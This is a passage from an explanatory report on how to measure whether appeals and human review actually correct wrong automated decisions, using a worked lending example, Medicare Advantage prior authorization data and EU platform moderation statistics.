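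Many studies attach such scales to a vignette, a short description of an invented case like Kim's loan. The researchers change one detail at random and compare the ratings. This is a good way to find out what changes the ratings, but the participants have lost nothing. Rasel and colleagues gave Bangladeshi students scenarios on topics including ride-sharing, beauty filters and targeted advertising. A student imagining an unfair beauty filter is in a very different situation from someone who has just lost a house purchase. The student also finishes the questionnaire in one sitting, while a refused applicant may wait weeks for an answer.

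In a conjoint experiment, like the one with job seekers, people choose between options whose features vary at random. The result is each feature's average effect on those choices, not the share of people who care about it. An appeal raised the chance that job seekers would choose a hiring system by 15.6 percentage points. If half the systems offered an appeal, everybody may have cared about appeals a little. Or about three in ten people may have always chosen the system with an appeal when only one had it, while the rest ignored appeals.

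Appeals in these experiments also required no effort or expense. Researchers could fix this cheaply by paying participants for a short task, having a model refuse some of them a bonus, and requiring ten minutes of form-filling to appeal. The losses would be small but real, and the researchers would see who thought an appeal was worth the trouble. The German bank customers had real money at stake but no refusal to contest.

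Field data come from people who were actually refused. A lender can survey them, count their complaints and see whether they apply again. But a missing complaint is hard to interpret, because the applicant may be satisfied, may have borrowed elsewhere, or may have decided that nobody would listen.

Surveys of people who appealed have a further weakness, because people who win tend to like the process. Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment in which the outcome affected fairness ratings more than the style of explanation did. Suppose that successful appellants give a lender 6 out of 7 and unsuccessful ones give it 3. If 31% of appeals succeed, the average is 3.9. If 60% succeed the following year, the average rises to 4.8, even though the lender treats people no better than before. A lender should therefore report unsuccessful appellants' ratings separately and survey people who never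 appealed.

### Measuring the review itself

Suppose the invented lender's reviewers now reverse 70% of the wrong refusals they see, up from the 50% assumed so far, and 10% of the correct ones. As before, one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, as does one in fifty rightly refused applicants.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
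| Appeals | 200 | 360 | 560 |
| Refusals reversed | 140 | 36 | 176 |
| Refusals upheld | 60 | 324 | 384 |

*Uptake*, the share of refused applicants who ask for a review, is 560 out of 20,000, or 2.8%. The reversal rate is 176 out of 560, or 31%. The correction rate is 140 out of 2,000, or 7%. It can also be written as a product:

*correction rate = uptake among the wrongly refused × share of their appeals that succeed*

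If 10% of people who are wrongly refused ask for a review, and reviewers correct 70% of those cases, review corrects 7% of all wrongful refusals. If twice as many of them asked and the reviewers performed the same, the rate would be 14%.

In the 36 *wrongful reversals*, a fifth of all reversals, reviewers approved loans that a careful person would have refused. A lender that counted every reversal as a corrected mistake would include these and claim a correction rate of 8.8%.

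*Time to decision* should run from the applicant's request until she can have the loan. An average can mislead here too. If nine appeals in ten take 5 days and the tenth takes 100, the average is about two weeks, although no applicant waits two weeks. The lender should also count people who give up while they wait, because leaving them out makes a slow process look better.

A lender that looks only at the reversal rate can easily miss differences between groups. Suppose the refused applicants fall into two groups of equal size with equally good cases, one fluent in the lender's language and the other not. Of the 200 wrongly refused people who appeal, 150 are fluent and 50 aren't, and appeals against sound refusals divide in the same proportion. The reviewers treat everyone alike, so both groups have a reversal rate of 31%, but the correction rate is 10.5% for the fluent group and 3.5% for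 the other.

Organisations publish the reversal rate more often than any other figure, but it is hard to interpret even without such differences. The next table varies one factor at a time.

| What changes | Appeals (wrong + sound refusals) | Reversals (wrong + sound refusals) | Reversal rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 + 360 | 140 + 36 | 31% | 7% |
| The reviewers make no mistakes | 200 + 360 | 200 + 0 | 36% | 10% |
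| The model gets half of its 20,000 refusals wrong | 1,000 + 200 | 700 + 20 | 60% | 7% |
| Only 40 rightly refused people appeal | 200 + 40 | 140 + 4 | 60% | 7% |
| The reviewers are soft on weak appeals | 200 + 360 | 140 + 196 | 60% | 7% |

Better review raises the reversal rate, but in this example even perfect review adds only 5 percentage points. A very inaccurate model, applicants who judge their own cases well, or lenient reviewers can each almost double the rate without correcting a larger share of mistakes. Someone who sees only the 60% reversal rate can't tell which of these produced it.

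### Appeals against health insurers

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. About half the people it covers, possibly more, are in private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it.

KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

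Multiplying the last two figures gives 9.3%, the share of all denials that an appeal changed. This still isn't a correction rate, because nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong.

KFF mentions that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff. They also count partial reversals as reversals. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request initially, or that the original request lacked a document. In the second case, the denial may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

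The success rate is probably high partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, particularly as doctors can help decide which denials are worth contesting. But if that explained everything, insurers with the fewest appeals should have the highest success rates. At Kaiser, which is unusual in running its own hospitals, patients appealed against just 1.6% of denials, and 51.0% of the appeals succeeded, the lowest success rate of any large insurer. At Centene, 95.5% succeeded. Centene also denied 12.3% of requests, the second-highest share, so poor initial decisions are a more plausible explanation there, though not a proven one.

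The figures for the government's own Medicare programme are very different. In 2022 people appealed against 6.4% of its prior authorization denials, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. The programme requires authorization for only a few services, such as some ambulance journeys and medical equipment, so we can't tell from the gap whose reviewers are better.

Since the start of 2026, insurers have had to publish the share of requests they approve after an appeal. Some members of Congress also want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often. An insurer could lower its reversal rate and avoid the penalty either by making fewer wrong denials or by upholding more of them on appeal.

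### Complaints to online platforms

Users of social media and online shops have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The act requires staff to supervise these complaints, but some of the reversals may involve very little human review.

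Platforms now report on a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says this makes them easier to compare. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the reports for the second half of 2025 to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Maynard warns that the services don't all define a complaint the same way.

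TikTok's reversal rate is almost five times YouTube's, but the gap is not a reliable measure of the quality of their reviewers or first decisions. YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other platform. It may receive unusually many hopeless complaints, which would lower its reversal rate. But YouTube itself judges which complaints are hopeless, and a platform that dismissed complaints too quickly would also have many suspensions and a low reversal rate.

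TikTok's figures show how an organisation can look both accurate and error-prone. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the same half-year and that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content. TikTok put the accuracy of those automated decisions at 97.6%. A reversal rate of 46.2% of complaints doesn't by itself contradict this, since people mostly complain when they think they have a case.

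The totals are harder to reconcile, because an error rate of 2.4% on roughly 105 million automated removals implies about 2.5 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The complaints may cover other kinds of decisions, such as account restrictions. TikTok may also define a mistake more narrowly when it measures accuracy than when it answers complaints. The two figures cannot be used to check each other until they cover the same decisions.

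#### Outside dispute bodies

Hardly any users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. The European Commission gives a figure of 52% for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok alone in the first half of 2025.

Much of that difference may come from how the bodies treat cases they can't examine. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. Where it did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Adding the defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't send the content.

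Most of the cases behind the 59% figure, over 2,100 of the nearly 3,000 that the centre examined, came from people who wanted a platform to take down content it had left up. The centre overturned 52% of decisions in cases where users had lost their own content, and 35% where their accounts had been suspended. The 35% figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 eligible users had asked for help with a suspension.

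Winning may also change nothing, because these decisions don't bind the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average and still doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do afterwards. Another body, User Rights, does keep track. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta. (Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth.)

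An evaluation should therefore follow each case to the end. For the lender, a reversal counts only once the applicant can draw the money.

### Stronger tests

Evaluation can reasonably start with ordinary records of appeals. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which the British data protection regulator issued before the new rules, tells organisations to record who asked for human intervention, who contested a decision and whether the decision changed. It also says they should analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the cases, the regulator may regard the decisions as solely automated. In a draft impact assessment for its updated guidance, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

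But these records can't supply a correction rate, because they say nothing about wrong decisions that nobody contested.

#### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct solution is to have independent experts decide a random sample of all refusals again, whether or not the applicant appealed. If our lender drew 500 of its 20,000 refusals, the experts should find about 50 mistakes. Allowing for chance, the lender could conclude that between 1,500 and 2,500 of its refusals were wrong. If the experts also checked the 176 reversals and agreed with 140, the correction rate would lie between about 6% and 9%. The second check is necessary because appeals would have corrected only three or four of the 50 mistakes in the sample, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

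The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Inspectors dropped 70 ineligible cases. Medical billing experts checked the rest against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the records in 162 cases where medical need was in question.

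The inspectors estimated that 13% of the prior authorization requests denied that week (1,631 of 12,273) met Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that is not in Medicare's rules.

The 13% figure may be too low. One physician could decide that a treatment was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary. The experts also had only the records that insurers supplied, so they would have missed patients whose best evidence was elsewhere. On the other hand, the inspectors couldn't determine whether Medicare's administrators would have allowed some of the insurers' stricter criteria, and an insurer might not accept that denials based on those criteria were mistakes.

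The study also checked whether insurers later reversed the denials. They reversed about 3% of prior authorization denials, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health care research company. Even if all of those denials had been wrong, the insurers would have corrected only about a quarter of the 13% that were wrong (3 ÷ 13). This ceiling is rough, because a sample of 250 contains only a handful of reversals, and at least one insurer reversed a denial only after the inspectors asked for the file. The ceiling is higher for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2018. Insurers overturned 86,193 of 1.5 million denials on appeal, which would be 44% of the mistakes if 13% of denials were wrong that year and every successful appeal concerned a wrong denial. Neither calculation measures the correction rate, but both suggest that most of the wrong denials stood, even though around three-quarters or more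 of the appeals succeeded.

#### Planting errors

A lender can also test its reviewers by adding files with known mistakes to their work, along with refusals known to be sound. In a similar test used in airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If the reviewers caught 70 out of 100 planted mistakes, the lender could be fairly confident that they catch between 61% and 79% of mistakes like those.

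When a lender tests reviewers by planting mistakes in files, it can only include mistakes it has thought of. If it never imagines that a hospital stay might explain a missed payment, no test file will include that case. Reviewers who know about the test may also work harder, which is a benefit if the tests continue indefinitely, but a one-week exercise would overstate how well they usually perform. Planted files also have no real applicant, so someone would have to play the applicant if a reviewer wanted to telephone.

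Agudo and colleagues used a version of this method when they deliberately gave participants some wrong advice. But a lender can't learn from a laboratory experiment how often its own staff catch a mistake when an applicant has sent in her bank statements.

#### Randomising the offer

The third method tests the offer of review rather than the reviewers. The lender could send a clearer notice to a randomly chosen half of its refused applicants and the usual notice to the rest. It usually couldn't withhold a review that the law requires, but it could vary how it offers one, for example by telephoning some applicants to ask whether they have anything to add.

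With 10,000 refusals in each half, about 100 of the wrongly refused applicants would appeal after the usual notice. If the clearer notice doubled that to 200, corrections would rise from 70 to 140. The lender would need experts to check the reversals, since otherwise it couldn't tell extra corrections from extra leniency.

An evaluation that randomises notices should also survey both halves of the applicants a few weeks later, whether or not they appealed. A notice could leave applicants calmer without leading to any more corrected mistakes. Randomising notices is especially useful because it lets evaluators measure reassurance and correction in the same population.

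The study by Xia and colleagues and the experiment about Kim's loan both randomised what participants read about appeals. The loans were imaginary, so no appeal could correct a real decision.

### Testing whether reassurance is calibrated

To test whether reassurance is calibrated, a researcher has to ask people for a numerical estimate of the chance that review will correct a wrong decision, and compare their estimates with the measured rate of correction.

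The wording needs care. A refused applicant has to suppose that the refusal was wrong, whatever she thinks of her own case. It also matters whether she supposes that somebody appeals, so the lender should ask two questions:

- Out of 100 people whom this lender wrongly refuses, how many will get their loan after a review?
- If one of those people asks for a review, how likely is it to succeed?

With the reviewers described above, the right answers are 7% and 70%. An applicant who answers 40% to both has far too much confidence in the lender's safeguards and too little in an appeal. On a single question about trust, she might score somewhere in the middle, and neither error would show. The two errors also call for different remedies. She needs to know that most mistakes go uncorrected because hardly anyone appeals, and that people with a good case should appeal.

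The researcher should report the typical size of the error as well as the average answer. If half the applicants answered 0 to the first question and half answered 14, the average would be exactly right, but every applicant would be wrong by 7 points. Comparing lenders would also help. If one corrects 7% of its mistakes and another 40%, and their customers are equally confident, then the customers' confidence has little to do with how well review works.

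Asking people separately how worried they feel would show whether their comfort comes from these beliefs. If a telephone call from the lender leaves applicants calmer but doesn't change their answers to the two questions, they may simply have liked being heard, and the call hasn't misled them about their chances.

In related work, Yang and colleagues asked people to guess how accurate each kind of adviser would be. But a person could judge the quality of advice well and still badly misjudge the chance that a lender will correct its mistakes. The job-seeker and loan experiments recorded choices and fairness ratings, which can't be compared with a correction rate.

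Medicare Advantage would be a good place to try the full test. Insurers already report how many denials people appeal and how many are overturned, and the inspectors have shown how to estimate the number of wrong denials. Researchers would have to repeat the inspectors' estimate with a larger sample and put the two questions to patients whose requests the same insurers had just refused.
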